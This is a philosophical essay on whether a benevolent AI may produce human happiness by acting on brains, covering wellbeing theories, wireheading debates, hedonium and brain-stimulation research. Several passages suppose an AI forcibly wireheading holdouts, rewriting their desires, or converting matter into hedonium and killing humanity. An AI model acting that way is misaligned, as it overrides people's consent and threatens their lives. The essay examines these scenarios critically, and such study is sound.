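# Should a Benevolent AI Be Barred from Controlling Human Emotions? Direct and Indirect Happiness

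## The question, and four ways an AI could make someone happy

A benevolent AI is one that aims at people's good and can achieve it. No such system exists, but people who think about where AI could lead have long discussed the idea. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "Friendly" AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, and the name, often shortened to FAI, caught on in online forums. Forum writers often discussed a case in which such an AI could act on people's brains to make them happy at will, leaving everything else about their lives unchanged. They call this wireheading, which means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain's reward or pleasure systems.

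May a benevolent AI control what people feel, and does the method matter if the resulting feeling is the same? Someone might think that an AI may cheer a person up by showing them things, but never by acting on their neurons. Someone else might find that distinction superstitious and care only whether the person agreed. People change one another's feelings all the time, by cooking a meal or telling a joke, so "control" has to mean more than influence. The AI differs from these people in that it can choose a feeling in advance and reliably produce it.

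### Ana and the four routes

Ana's brother has died. She is grieving, has stopped working, and has lost touch with most of her friends. An AI can make her feel happy in any of four ways, each to the same degree and for the same length of time.

An AI could make Ana happier after her brother's death in four ways. It could act on her brain so that she feels fine even though she knows he is dead, with no experience or event prompting the feeling. This is direct happiness. It could instead feed her senses a world in which he is alive and she hears his voice when he phones on Sundays, and her own emotions would respond as they always did. This is indirect happiness. It could also change what she cares about, weakening her attachment to him and strengthening interests that her present life already satisfies. Finally, it could change her real circumstances, for instance by helping her find company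 and work, and let her mood improve as a result.

Happiness is indirect when it is a response to an experience, and direct when the feeling is produced without one. The distinction does not depend on whether the technology is a brain implant or a headset. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that uses electrodes on the brain to give people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. The resulting happiness is indirect, because the electrodes produce the experience of writing a novel or making a friend, and the pleasure is a response to that experience.

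Nozick also described a "transformation machine", which turns its user into whatever sort of person they would like to be, and a "result machine", which brings about in the world any result the user would have produced. The first resembles changing what Ana cares about, except that the machine's user picks the new self, while the AI might pick Ana's for her. The second resembles changing her circumstances. Nozick was most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us. The same objection would apply to an AI that wrote Ana's messages to her friends and did her job, even if the friends and the job were real.

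| Route | Her beliefs | Her desires | Her circumstances | Her ability to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on her brain (direct happiness) | True: she knows he is dead | Unchanged: she still wants him back, in vain | Unchanged | She knows enough to object but may feel no urge to |
| A simulated world (indirect happiness) | False: she believes he is alive | Unchanged: she still wants him alive, and wrongly thinks he is | Unchanged, and she takes no part in them | None, as long as she takes the simulation for reality |
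| Changing what she cares about | True | Altered: she no longer much wants him back | Unchanged | She can speak, but has lost the desires she would have spoken for |
| Changing her circumstances | True, if the AI is open about its part | Unchanged: she gets company and work, though not her brother | Better, though he is still dead | Intact, if the AI is open about its part |

The last column is about objecting after the change. Ana might have agreed beforehand to any of these, including the simulation, and then forgotten that she did. In a version of the machine that Nozick published in 1989, users forget that they plugged in.

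It is doubtful that new company and work could make Ana as happy as an electrode could. They are sensible places to start, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) lists supportive relationships and engaging, challenging activity among the chief correlates of happiness. But correlation does not show which causes which. People also adapt to many changes in their lives and drift back towards their earlier level of happiness, although researchers now mostly think that early claims about a fixed "set point" went too far. Autonomy is on the same list of correlates, so an AI that arranged everything for Ana could reduce the happiness it was trying to produce. The example sets these doubts aside and stipulates that every route makes her equally happy. Otherwise, someone might prefer one route only because it produced more happiness.

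### What "the same happiness" could mean

The stipulation is ambiguous because "happiness" has several meanings. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025), people use the word for an emotional state in about two thirds of cases, and in the rest for wellbeing, meaning whatever is ultimately good for a person. Wellbeing needs separate treatment, since it is an open question whether it consists only of feeling happy. Even when "happiness" refers to a state of mind, it has at least three senses.

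One sense is pleasure, in which a person is happy if their experience is pleasant on balance. Another is emotional condition, a broad state opposite to depression or anxiety. Daniel Haybron (2022), in *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, takes happiness in this sense to consist largely in dispositions, such as being prone to a relaxed or cheerful mood, so part of Ana's happiness may be something she isn't feeling at the moment. The last is life satisfaction, a favourable attitude towards one's life as a whole.

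A person can have one of these without another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on happiness describes someone in deep distress who keeps so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, though she breaks down in tears in the odd quiet moment. She has pleasure but is in a bad emotional condition. A suffering artist may be depressed and still wholeheartedly affirm her life, because she cares about other things, not her feelings. Some pleasures, such as that of eating a cracker, seem too slight to affect happiness. In *Happiness and pleasure*, Haybron (2001) gives this as one reason for denying that happiness is pleasure.

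The AI would have to do something different for each sense of happiness. To give Ana pleasure, it could produce a pleasant feeling throughout her day and leave her grief intact, so that she wept whenever the feeling stopped. To improve her emotional condition, it would have to change which moods she is prone to, a deeper change that would keep affecting her even when the AI was doing nothing. To make her satisfied with her life, it might not have to touch her feelings at all. A person's values leave it largely open how good a life must be to count as good enough, so the AI could just lower Ana's standard. The encyclopedia gives the example of a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis because he now sees it from another angle, though he may still think himself worse off.

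So the "felt happiness" that all four routes produce equally has to be pleasure and emotional condition together. It can't include life satisfaction, because that is partly a judgement. Ana might feel cheerful, know why, and still judge that her life is going badly.

### Whether Ana is better off

A theory of wellbeing is an account of what makes a life good for the person living it. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted these theories into three types, a division that is now standard according to *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*.

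According to hedonism, a life goes well for a person exactly to the extent that it feels good. Jeremy Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Both are equal in the example, so at first sight Ana does equally well on every route, and the AI may as well use whichever is easiest and most reliable. John Stuart Mill would have disagreed, because he thought some pleasures are better in quality than others. Ana's pleasure in a friend's company might be better in this way than a pleasant feeling that isn't about anything. Critics of Mill have long objected that if something other than pleasantness makes a pleasure "higher", a hedonist can't count it as a reason to prefer that pleasure.

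Bentham's view has a more troubling consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates it with a choice between a fulfilling human life of eighty years and the life of a barely sentient oyster that feels a faint pleasure for as long as you like. If Bentham was right, the oyster's life would be the better one if it were long enough. Some people accept that, and many don't. An AI able to keep Ana faintly content for a thousand years would face this choice in practice.

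According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that what the person wants actually comes about. Ana wants her brother to be alive, not just to experience him as alive, so the simulation leaves that desire as unfulfilled as before. Direct happiness doesn't fulfill it either, though if she also wants to feel better, it satisfies that desire. New company and work satisfy some of her desires but not the strongest one.

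Changing what Ana cares about raises a problem for desire theories. If the theory adds up satisfied desires over a lifetime, the AI could make her better off by giving her desires that are trivial to satisfy. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. The drug is free and unlimited, and going without it causes severe suffering. Someone who takes it up gains one satisfied desire a day, but it is hard to see any reason to start. Many desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. If Ana wants to remain someone who loved her brother, that desire counts against removing it.

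Another version counts only the desires a person would have if fully informed. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on wellbeing explains, satisfying a desire benefits a person only if they actually have it. So if Ana doesn't want direct happiness now, then on this theory she gains nothing by getting it, even if, as the AI could claim, she would ask for it if she knew what it was like.

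According to objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The simulation looks worst on this theory because it takes away Ana's knowledge of her brother's death and gives her only the appearance of a relationship. Direct happiness leaves her knowledge intact but gives her no new friends. Changing her circumstances does best because it gives her real company and real work. But the list may well include pleasure, in which case all four routes give her something. On hybrid theories, goods like friendship benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them. Ana in deep grief may then be getting little from the friends she still has, and an AI that restored her capacity to enjoy them would do her a great deal of good, even if it did so by acting on her brain.

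### How strong a constraint

None of these theories settles whether the AI may act. The same encyclopedia entry points out that a person could hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose all paternalistic interference in their lives. Concluding that the AI should act because Ana would be better off requires a further premise, such as the consequentialist one that an act is right only insofar as it maximises good states of affairs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*). An AI that followed this principle and accepted hedonism would have no reason to wait for Ana's agreement unless waiting made someone happier.

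A constraint blocks this. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) defines constraints as moral restrictions that may require an agent not to maximise the good, and that don't come from the agent's special relationships. For the AI, a constraint is a rule that forbids an action even when the action would make people better off. Showing that Ana would gain from direct happiness therefore doesn't refute a constraint on it. Showing that she would lose doesn't establish one either, because an AI that aims at her good would then hold back without a constraint.

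The strongest constraint forbids the AI from ever producing Ana's happiness by the forbidden route, even if she begs for it and nothing else has helped. McNaughton and Rawling offer a parallel from Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. A weaker constraint allows the route only with Ana's consent. If she refuses, the AI may not use it, however bad her state becomes.

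A still weaker rule is a presumption that strong reasons can defeat. The AI must normally leave Ana's feelings alone, but it could act without her agreement if the danger were serious enough, for example if she were about to kill herself. Philosophers call a prohibition that gives way when the reasons against it are strong enough a threshold constraint, as Rawling explains in *Deontology*. Even Nozick, a firm defender of individual rights, may have allowed for one. In *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, Boaheng and Cooper read a footnote of his as permitting people to violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

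How much a presumption protects Ana depends almost entirely on its threshold. If only a catastrophe can override it, she has about as much protection as under a consent rule, because her grief is far from catastrophic. If the AI can override it whenever she is mistaken about what would make her happy, she has hardly any protection. Psychologists have found that people tend to make systematic errors when predicting what will make them happy, and the AI would always predict better. A person might also want different constraints for different routes, such as never allowing the AI to change what Ana cares about, allowing the simulation only with her consent, and placing no constraint on helping her find a job.

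### What the thought experiment assumes

Ana's case assumes that the AI is competent, means well and has the power to do what it intends. Nozick made similar assumptions when he had "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" supply his machine, and he thought it beside the point to ask whether anyone could build it. These assumptions isolate the moral question, because if the AI might act incompetently, an objection to direct happiness could just be an objection to incompetence.

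Some arguments depend on dropping one of them. Competence includes knowing how happy Ana is, and existing measures are a poor basis for that. They can correctly show which groups are happier than others while being wrong about how happy anyone is, much as bad thermometers can still show that Minnesota is colder than Florida. Good intentions are no easier to guarantee. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes an early proposal to train AIs to recognise pictures of smiling people and treat those pictures as rewards, so that the mature system would value human happiness. The obvious worry is that it would value smiles instead. Power matters because Ana's friends would have some way to get her out of the simulation if the AI could be stopped, but could do so only with its permission if it were all-powerful.

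Even a consequentialist who rejects constraints in principle could want to build one into a real AI for reasons like these, as a safeguard against error. That case for a rule weakens as the AI becomes more reliable, unlike an objection to what direct happiness would do to Ana even when everything goes to plan.

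## The argument that the AI should produce happiness directly

Some forum writers have argued that if an AI really aims at what is best for Ana, it should act on her brain, and on everyone else's too. Their argument needs four premises:

1. A life goes well to the extent that it feels good.
2. The AI can give people more good feeling by acting on their brains than by any other means.
3. The AI should do whatever makes lives go best, unless someone's right forbids it.
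4. No right forbids the AI to act on people's brains.

Anyone who denies that the AI should produce happiness directly has to reject at least one of these four premises. The first is hedonism. The second is a prediction about technology, and it drops the stipulation that every route makes Ana equally happy. Electrodes might give her a more intense feeling than any job or friend could, or the same feeling using fewer resources, leaving the AI more to use for others. The third premise makes the AI a consequentialist except where a constraint applies, and the fourth removes that exception.

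### Whether distrust of easy pleasure is out of date

According to one forum defence of wireheading, people live to explore the complexity in nature or in other people's work, to create new complexity for others to explore, and to enjoy plain pleasures. Exploring and creating are worth doing, on this view, because of the enjoyment they bring. An AI that could rewire brains could supply that enjoyment directly, so a mathematician could have the thrill of a proof without proving anything.

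Many people recoil from the idea of an AI producing happiness directly, and its defenders offer an explanation. In our world, people have to explore and create to survive. Anyone who did nothing but enjoy themselves would soon be in trouble, so it makes sense to be suspicious of easy pleasure. But if an AI grew the food, cured the diseases and kept everyone safe, that suspicion would no longer protect anyone. Jeff Kaufman (2012), in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, raises the similar possibility that people think less of the pleasure drugs give only because drugs tend to make lives worse overall.

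This explanation answers one objection to direct happiness, that it leads people to neglect things they need, but it doesn't rule out others. Someone who learned to cook to save money may keep cooking after getting rich, because by then they care about cooking. In the same way, people might have started exploring because they had to and now value it for its own sake.

The explanation also assumes that the AI has taken over everything people need to do. Until then, a person in unvarying bliss would be in danger, because no situation would feel worse than another and nothing would prompt them to act. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* agrees that, for the foreseeable future, even strict utilitarians should work towards happiness that still varies with people's circumstances.

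### Pills for the joy of discovery

The futurist Greg Stock put a version of this argument to Yudkowsky, who describes the exchange in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. Stock predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace real discoveries. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible too, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

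So the two men disagreed about hedonism, not technology. Yudkowsky mainly argues that a good result of an action need not be the only reason for it. If he gets a headache while writing and takes ibuprofen, he is glad to be rid of the pain, but he may also want to get on with his writing. Likewise, a scientist can enjoy discovering something and also want to have discovered it. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result of our actions that counts, not just the most important one.

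Yudkowsky doesn't value discoveries or art apart from people. He sees no value in a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody looks at them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it, and the pill supplies only the joy. He says he would refuse to enter a simulated world even if he could take a pill to forget it was simulated.

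The exchange shows that a person can coherently want something besides happiness, but that doesn't refute the first premise, because people want many things that do them no good. A hedonist can agree that Yudkowsky wants real discoveries but deny that they make his life better, except through how they make him feel.

One reader who commented on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* doubted that a pill could produce the joy of discovery. Someone who took it would look for their achievement, find nothing, and feel that something was wrong. The pill could prevent this by also making them believe they had discovered something, but then their joy would be a response to a false belief. Or it could produce a pleasant feeling that isn't about anything, which would be direct happiness but not the joy of discovery. If this is right, the second premise is more plausible for plain pleasure than for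 emotions like pride, which seem to have to be about something.

Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, argues that people want more than pleasure. He asks them to imagine a machine that would give them the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life. After connecting them, scientists would launch them into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody could ever interfere. He reports that most people turn this down. Since people can be wrong about their own desires, he adds evidence that wanting and liking depend on different, though overlapping, processes in the brain. He concludes that we can't make an AI friendly just by programming it to maximise pleasure.

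The launch into space makes the first step hard to interpret, because someone might refuse only to avoid being cut off from everyone else. A reader also pointed out that Muehlhauser's case works only against the argument that people want nothing but pleasure and the AI should maximise what they want. The four premises include neither claim, and a hedonist can accept that people want other things too.

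### Whether valuing discovery is just a feeling of approval

Forum hedonists answer Yudkowsky more directly. They argue that he knows he values discovery because his brain produces a feeling of approval when he thinks about it, and that the same is true of everything anyone values. So they ask why the AI shouldn't skip the discovery and produce as much of the approval as possible.

The best answer in the forum debate is a case where someone wants to save a friend who is about to fall off a cliff. They could pull the friend back, or they could have their own brain altered so that they believed they had done so while the friend fell to their death. They would feel the same satisfaction either way, but they wanted the friend to be safe, not the satisfaction. People may find out what they want through a feeling of approval without that feeling being what they want.

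A hedonist would also choose the real rescue, because the fall ends a life that could have contained more pleasure. To remove that difference in pleasure, suppose that two mathematicians are equally happy with their proofs, but one proof contains a mistake that nobody will ever find and that never affects anything. Both wanted to prove the theorem and only one did, so two people can feel the same pleasure even though only one of them got what they wanted. A hedonist can still insist that the two lives go equally well, and the example doesn't refute this.

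The person who gave the cliff example conceded that they would be content to wirehead if everything worth doing would get done just as well without them. So they objected to what wireheading would stop them from doing, not to the pleasure. The defenders of direct happiness have in mind a world close to the one this person described.

The appeal to approval also causes trouble for hedonism. If people value discovery only through a feeling of approval, and that means discovery doesn't really matter, then pleasure doesn't really matter either, since people approve of it in the same way. Hedonists do better with another argument from the same debate, that pain is bad because of how it feels and not because of anyone's attitude to it. This is hard to deny, but it shows only that feelings matter, not that nothing else does.

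Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested defining happiness as whatever a person's final reason for acting is. Hedonism then can't be false, but the second premise becomes doubtful, because electrodes no longer guarantee happiness. If Yudkowsky's final reason for doing research is to make real discoveries, then his "happiness" consists partly in making them, and a pill can't provide that. The argument works only if "happiness" means a feeling throughout.

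These exchanges neither refute hedonism nor give people who reject it a reason to change their minds. The argument needs hedonism as a premise.

### What the savings would buy

Defenders of direct happiness also argue that it is more efficient, because stimulating a brain takes less energy than building a world for it to explore. An AI trying to produce the most happiness from limited resources would therefore stimulate brains, and anyone who insisted on an environment to play in would be using resources that could keep other creatures in bliss.

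Invented numbers show what this depends on. Suppose the AI has 1,000 units of resources. A simulated world costs 10 units per person and direct stimulation costs 1, in each case for a whole life. Both make a person equally happy, so count each happy life as 1 unit of happiness. If 100 people exist, and creating a new person costs nothing beyond their stimulation, the AI has these options:

| Plan | Existing people made happy | New people created | Resources left | Total happiness |
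|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated worlds for everyone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Direct stimulation for everyone | 100 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| Direct stimulation for everyone, plus new people | 100 | 900 | 0 | 1,000 |

The 100 existing people are equally happy under either method, so the 900 units saved by the more efficient method matter only if the AI uses them to create more people and each extra happy person counts as a gain. Total utilitarians, who add up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, think each extra happy person does count as a gain. In their view, each person who keeps a simulated world uses nine extra units and so prevents nine happy lives. Someone who cares about average happiness will be indifferent between the three plans, because the average is 1 in all of them. Someone who thinks the AI has reason to make people happy, but no reason to create more happy people, will also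 be indifferent.

Direct stimulation is better for existing people if the AI doesn't have enough resources to give them all simulated worlds. With 500 people, it could give 100 of them simulated worlds and the other 400 would get nothing. Or it could make all 500 happy by direct stimulation and have 500 units left, enough to move 55 of them into simulated worlds at 9 extra units each. Direct stimulation would also be better for existing people if the AI used the resources it saved to extend their lives. But the forum argument is about an AI that can keep everyone safe until the end of the universe, and an AI that powerful seems unlikely to run short of resources for a few billion people.

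People disagree about whether an extra happy life is a gain. Kaufman thinks it matters a great deal whether the future contains 10 billion happy people or several orders of magnitude more. Forum defenders of wireheading add that any creature that could exist would surely choose permanent bliss over never existing, and that possible creatures vastly outnumber actual ones. Their critics reply that it is unclear how an AI could give weight to the preferences of creatures that never exist, since nobody misses out if the AI doesn't create the extra 900 people.

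Adding up happiness also has consequences that many defenders of bliss wouldn't like. Suppose the AI could use a hundredth of a unit to create a faintly contented life with a fiftieth of the happiness of a blissful one. With its 1,000 units, it could create 100,000 of these lives. Their total happiness would be 2,000, twice as much as in the plan with 1,000 blissful people. Parfit called this sort of result the Repugnant Conclusion. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) notes that most people would intuitively prefer the smaller population with better lives. An AI that only added up happiness would have to give up Ana's bliss to create the larger population.

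### Replacing people with hedonium

If the AI should produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, it isn't clear why it should keep human brains. A brain does many things besides feeling pleasure, and it has many mechanisms that produce unhappiness. Something simpler could presumably feel as much pleasure using fewer resources. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" in a 2012 essay for an arrangement of the universe's resources that produces as much pleasure as possible. LessWrong describes hedonium as a uniform substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of supreme bliss.

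Suppose a tenth of a unit of hedonium contains as much happiness as one blissful human life. The AI's 1,000 units would then produce 10,000 units of happiness, ten times as much as stimulating human brains. The argument, which started from what would be best for Ana, would then imply that the AI should replace her with hedonium.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes what would happen if a superintelligent AI discovered that hedonistic utilitarianism was objectively true and acted on it. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that leads to the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI would convert as much matter as it could into hedonium, and we would all die. If the people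 who built the AI could choose its values, they would have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI would convert nearly everything but leave the Milky Way for humans and other animals. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, so only a tiny fraction of the total would be lost. Bostrom was inclined to prefer this option. He accepted that it would mean not always putting morality first, but thought that a person could choose it and still give morality great weight.

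In a blog post, *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), Häggström doubts Bostrom's reasoning for sparing the Milky Way. The other galaxies become hedonium whichever option the AI takes, so only the Milky Way matters to the choice. It might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings if spared, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones if converted. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, sparing it would be far worse than anything anyone has ever done. Häggström compares Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are alive and well. But he admits he too would prefer to spare the Milky Way.

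If Häggström is right, people who would spare humanity must either reject hedonistic utilitarianism or admit that they would knowingly do something terrible. Rejecting the theory seems more reasonable, because their preference is some evidence that pleasure isn't all that matters. The evidence isn't strong, since humans aren't neutral about being replaced.

Under the same theory, a universe with nobody in it could even be the best outcome. Häggström imagines an AI discovering that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The highest achievable total of happiness minus suffering would then be zero, so the AI would try to exterminate them all. This discovery is possible even though many people say they are mostly happy, because evolution might have given us very inaccurate views of our own happiness.

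Some people welcome hedonium. *Hedonium is AI Alignment* argues that people who dislike the idea are confusing what they value with its usual signs. In its example, Jack has to choose between a large pile of $1 bills and a smaller pile of $100 bills that is worth more. He is too far away to read the bills, so he picks the larger pile. Similarly, the essay claims, we prefer humans because they are conscious, and varied lives because variety is enjoyable. It concludes that once we see this, we should prefer a life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss to an ordinary, fairly happy one.

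But Jack's choice is a mistake only because he wants money and doesn't care how big the pile is. Someone who wants real friends may want them for themselves, not as a sign of bliss. The essay also argues for adding up the value of each moment, on the grounds that a complete description of people's experiences leaves out nothing that could make a combination of experiences better or worse than the sum of its parts. This doesn't follow, because a complete list of the experiences in a life already determines how varied they are, and that variety could affect how good the combination is.

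### People who refuse

Even people who accept hedonism may not want the AI to use force. Kaufman imagines a society in which people usually save up for wireheading and plug in at thirty, but a few refuse. If only happiness matters, a government programme to put wires in their brains could be right, and perhaps even obligatory, because the harm of forcing them is small compared with the happiness they would feel for the rest of their lives. Kaufman finds this repellent, even assuming that the pleasure is as good as any other.

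Kaufman then asks whether satisfying preferences might be what matters, but finds problems with that too. A small child may badly want a glowing coal from the fire, but a parent shouldn't hand it over. A fetus has no preferences yet, but it still seems wrong for its mother to drink heavily and cause the child suffering later. Kaufman doesn't know how to reconcile these cases with the case of the holdouts. He thinks happiness fits his intuitions better than preferences do, and that the intuitions it doesn't fit might be wrong.

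The examples of the child and the fetus don't show that it is all right to force an adult, because they are about what is good for someone, which doesn't settle who gets to decide. The child doesn't understand what the coal will do, and the fetus has no wishes to override, whereas an adult who refuses stimulation can know that it would feel wonderful and still not want it.

Bostrom warned that an AI told to make us happy could go wrong by putting electrodes in people's pleasure centres. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* blames this partly on the AI considering how people will feel later but ignoring what they think of the plan now. Forum defenders of wireheading reply that the AI could also change what holdouts want, so that they would be glad of their bliss. That would end their complaints, but it wouldn't show that the AI had been entitled to change their desires.

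The fourth premise is the weakest. Its only support in the case for direct happiness is the consequentialist view that there are no such rights, which anyone who believes in them already rejects. The third premise is more plausible because it allows for rights, but it can't justify replacing people with hedonium unless "what makes lives go best" includes creating new lives and ending existing ones.

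The fourth premise is much more plausible when someone asks for direct happiness. If Ana understands what the AI is offering and wants it, it is hard to see which of her rights the AI would violate. The argument also doesn't require hedonism in her case, only that feeling better would be good for her, that she wouldn't lose something more important, and that the AI can do what it promises.

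## What brain stimulation shows about producing happiness

The argument for direct happiness assumes that an AI could give people more good feeling by acting on their brains than by any other means. Researchers have put electrodes into the brains of rats and patients since the 1950s, so there is some evidence about this. But an electrode that gets a strong reaction out of someone might be making them crave more stimulation, or just making them more active, rather than making them happy.

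### Rats that stimulated themselves

The research started by accident. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place in an open field where it had received a pulse of current in its brain. He and Peter Milner then let the rat switch on the current itself, and it worked hard to do so. They never confirmed the exact position of the electrode's tip, but an x-ray suggested it was in or near the septal area, a group of structures just above the hypothalamus in the middle of the brain.

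*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported how rats responded to electrical stimulation of different parts of the brain. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the procedure. For three hours, pressing a lever sent current into the rat's brain, and for another half hour the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner calculated the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. If that share was higher when the lever delivered current, they took the stimulation to be rewarding. They thought stimulation of the septal area might control the rats more strongly than any reward in earlier animal experiments. At some other sites the rats did everything they could to avoid the stimulation, and at many sites it made no difference.

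The stimulation site also affected how fast rats pressed the pedal. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, found that they pressed about 200 times an hour for sites at the front of the forebrain, 5,000 for the posterior hypothalamus and up to 7,000 for part of the midbrain. After the first hour, rats pressed a pedal that did nothing at most about five times an hour.

Olds considered whether confinement in a small box was making the rats press the pedal compulsively, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. Over four days, the rats' average time on the first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds to 12. They hadn't yet been stimulated that day, so they were running towards something they had learned to expect. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet before they could stimulate themselves again. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks to get stimulation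 than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours tolerated to get food.

These tests make it unlikely that the current just made the rats more active. They don't show that the rats enjoyed the stimulation, because animals and people can work hard for things that give them little pleasure. A smoker may go out in the rain for a cigarette he barely enjoys. *Dopamine and Beyond* notes that rats choose stimulation over food and water, and that a rat works harder for it just after receiving some. That could be because the stimulation feels wonderful, or because each pulse makes the rat want another.

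### Wanting and liking

Olds originally thought the rats pressed because the stimulation was pleasant. As *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* explains, later studies suggested that this sort of behaviour shows only that an animal wants something, not that it likes it. Wanting here means motivation to get a reward, and liking means the pleasure of having it.

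The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge built a theory of addiction on this distinction. Like most researchers in the 1980s, they first believed that the brain chemical dopamine produces pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds.

To measure liking separately from what a rat will work for, researchers put a sweet solution in its mouth and watch its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. In one experiment, researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips at sweetness as much as normal rats. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue or eat more food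 but did not increase their lip-licking. In both cases, changing dopamine activity changed how much the rats wanted rewards but not how much they liked them.

Robinson and Berridge report that in people, too, suppressing dopamine reduces how much they want rewards but not how much they like them. Parkinson's patients, who are short of dopamine, can be apathetic about food and still give milkshakes normal ratings. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for saline. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

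An AI that judged its success by behaviour, such as how eagerly Ana sought its stimulation, could leave her craving something that gave her no pleasure.

Some researchers doubt that wanting and liking are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Edmund Rolls's theory that the same reward both motivates an animal to work for it and produces an emotion when the animal gets it. On this theory, "wanting" in Berridge's sense is mainly a learned tendency to approach rewards, which is narrower than working towards a goal. If Rolls is right, an animal that deliberately works for stimulation probably does like it. But the cocaine users worked for their low dose and reported feeling nothing. Facial reactions aren't perfect evidence of liking either, since a rat might lick its lips without feeling any pleasure.

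If liking has its own circuits, an AI that wanted Ana to be happy should act on those, but they are harder to target. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, they are small and fragile, while the circuits for wanting are large and robust. Researchers have found "hedonic hotspots", small areas where the right intervention makes rats lick their lips more at sugar. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) lists several, including parts of the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, and maps another. The brain's own opioids seem to matter for human pleasure too. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave people a drug that blocks opioid receptors, and the participants got less pleasure from erotic pictures. The drug reduced brain activity when the pictures appeared, but not while people were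 anticipating them.

These experiments change how much a rat enjoys a taste or a person enjoys a picture. The pleasure is still a response to an experience, so the experiments don't show that anyone can produce direct happiness. To show that, people would have to report feeling good with no experience prompting it.

### What patients felt

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, was among the first to try this with people. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* cites his 1964 report that stimulating the septal region caused some sexual arousal in 54 patients, but never orgasm. The paper adds that researchers disagree about whether stimulation there gives pleasure or only a craving for more.

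*When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes an experiment that Heath's group published in 1963 on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. He had a lever and a button that each activated an electrode the researchers had labelled "rewarding" or "aversive", and they kept changing which electrode each one activated. The design came from the animal experiments and has the same weakness, which is that pressing shows what the man would work for but not how the stimulation felt. Heath also collected patients' own reports. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, also from 1963, he concluded from two patients that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

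Surgeons also tried septal stimulation for severe pain, with mixed results. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes a man with cancer in his spine and hip who was comfortable and felt no pain while the current was on. He was the only one of six patients in his group to get satisfactory relief. In another group, 12 of 19 patients got partial relief. Weak currents eased the pain, and stronger ones produced wellbeing and relaxation, which suggests that the patients felt more than pain relief. Other patients felt flushed or sick.

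*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known bad outcome. The patient was a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus. She had been in chronic pain for over a decade, according to io9's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*. The stimulation gave her erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She got an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged someone else to limit her access, but soon demanded the device back each time. In the last two years the account covers, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and did almost nothing. Portenoy and colleagues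 also found that her verbal abilities got worse during stimulation.

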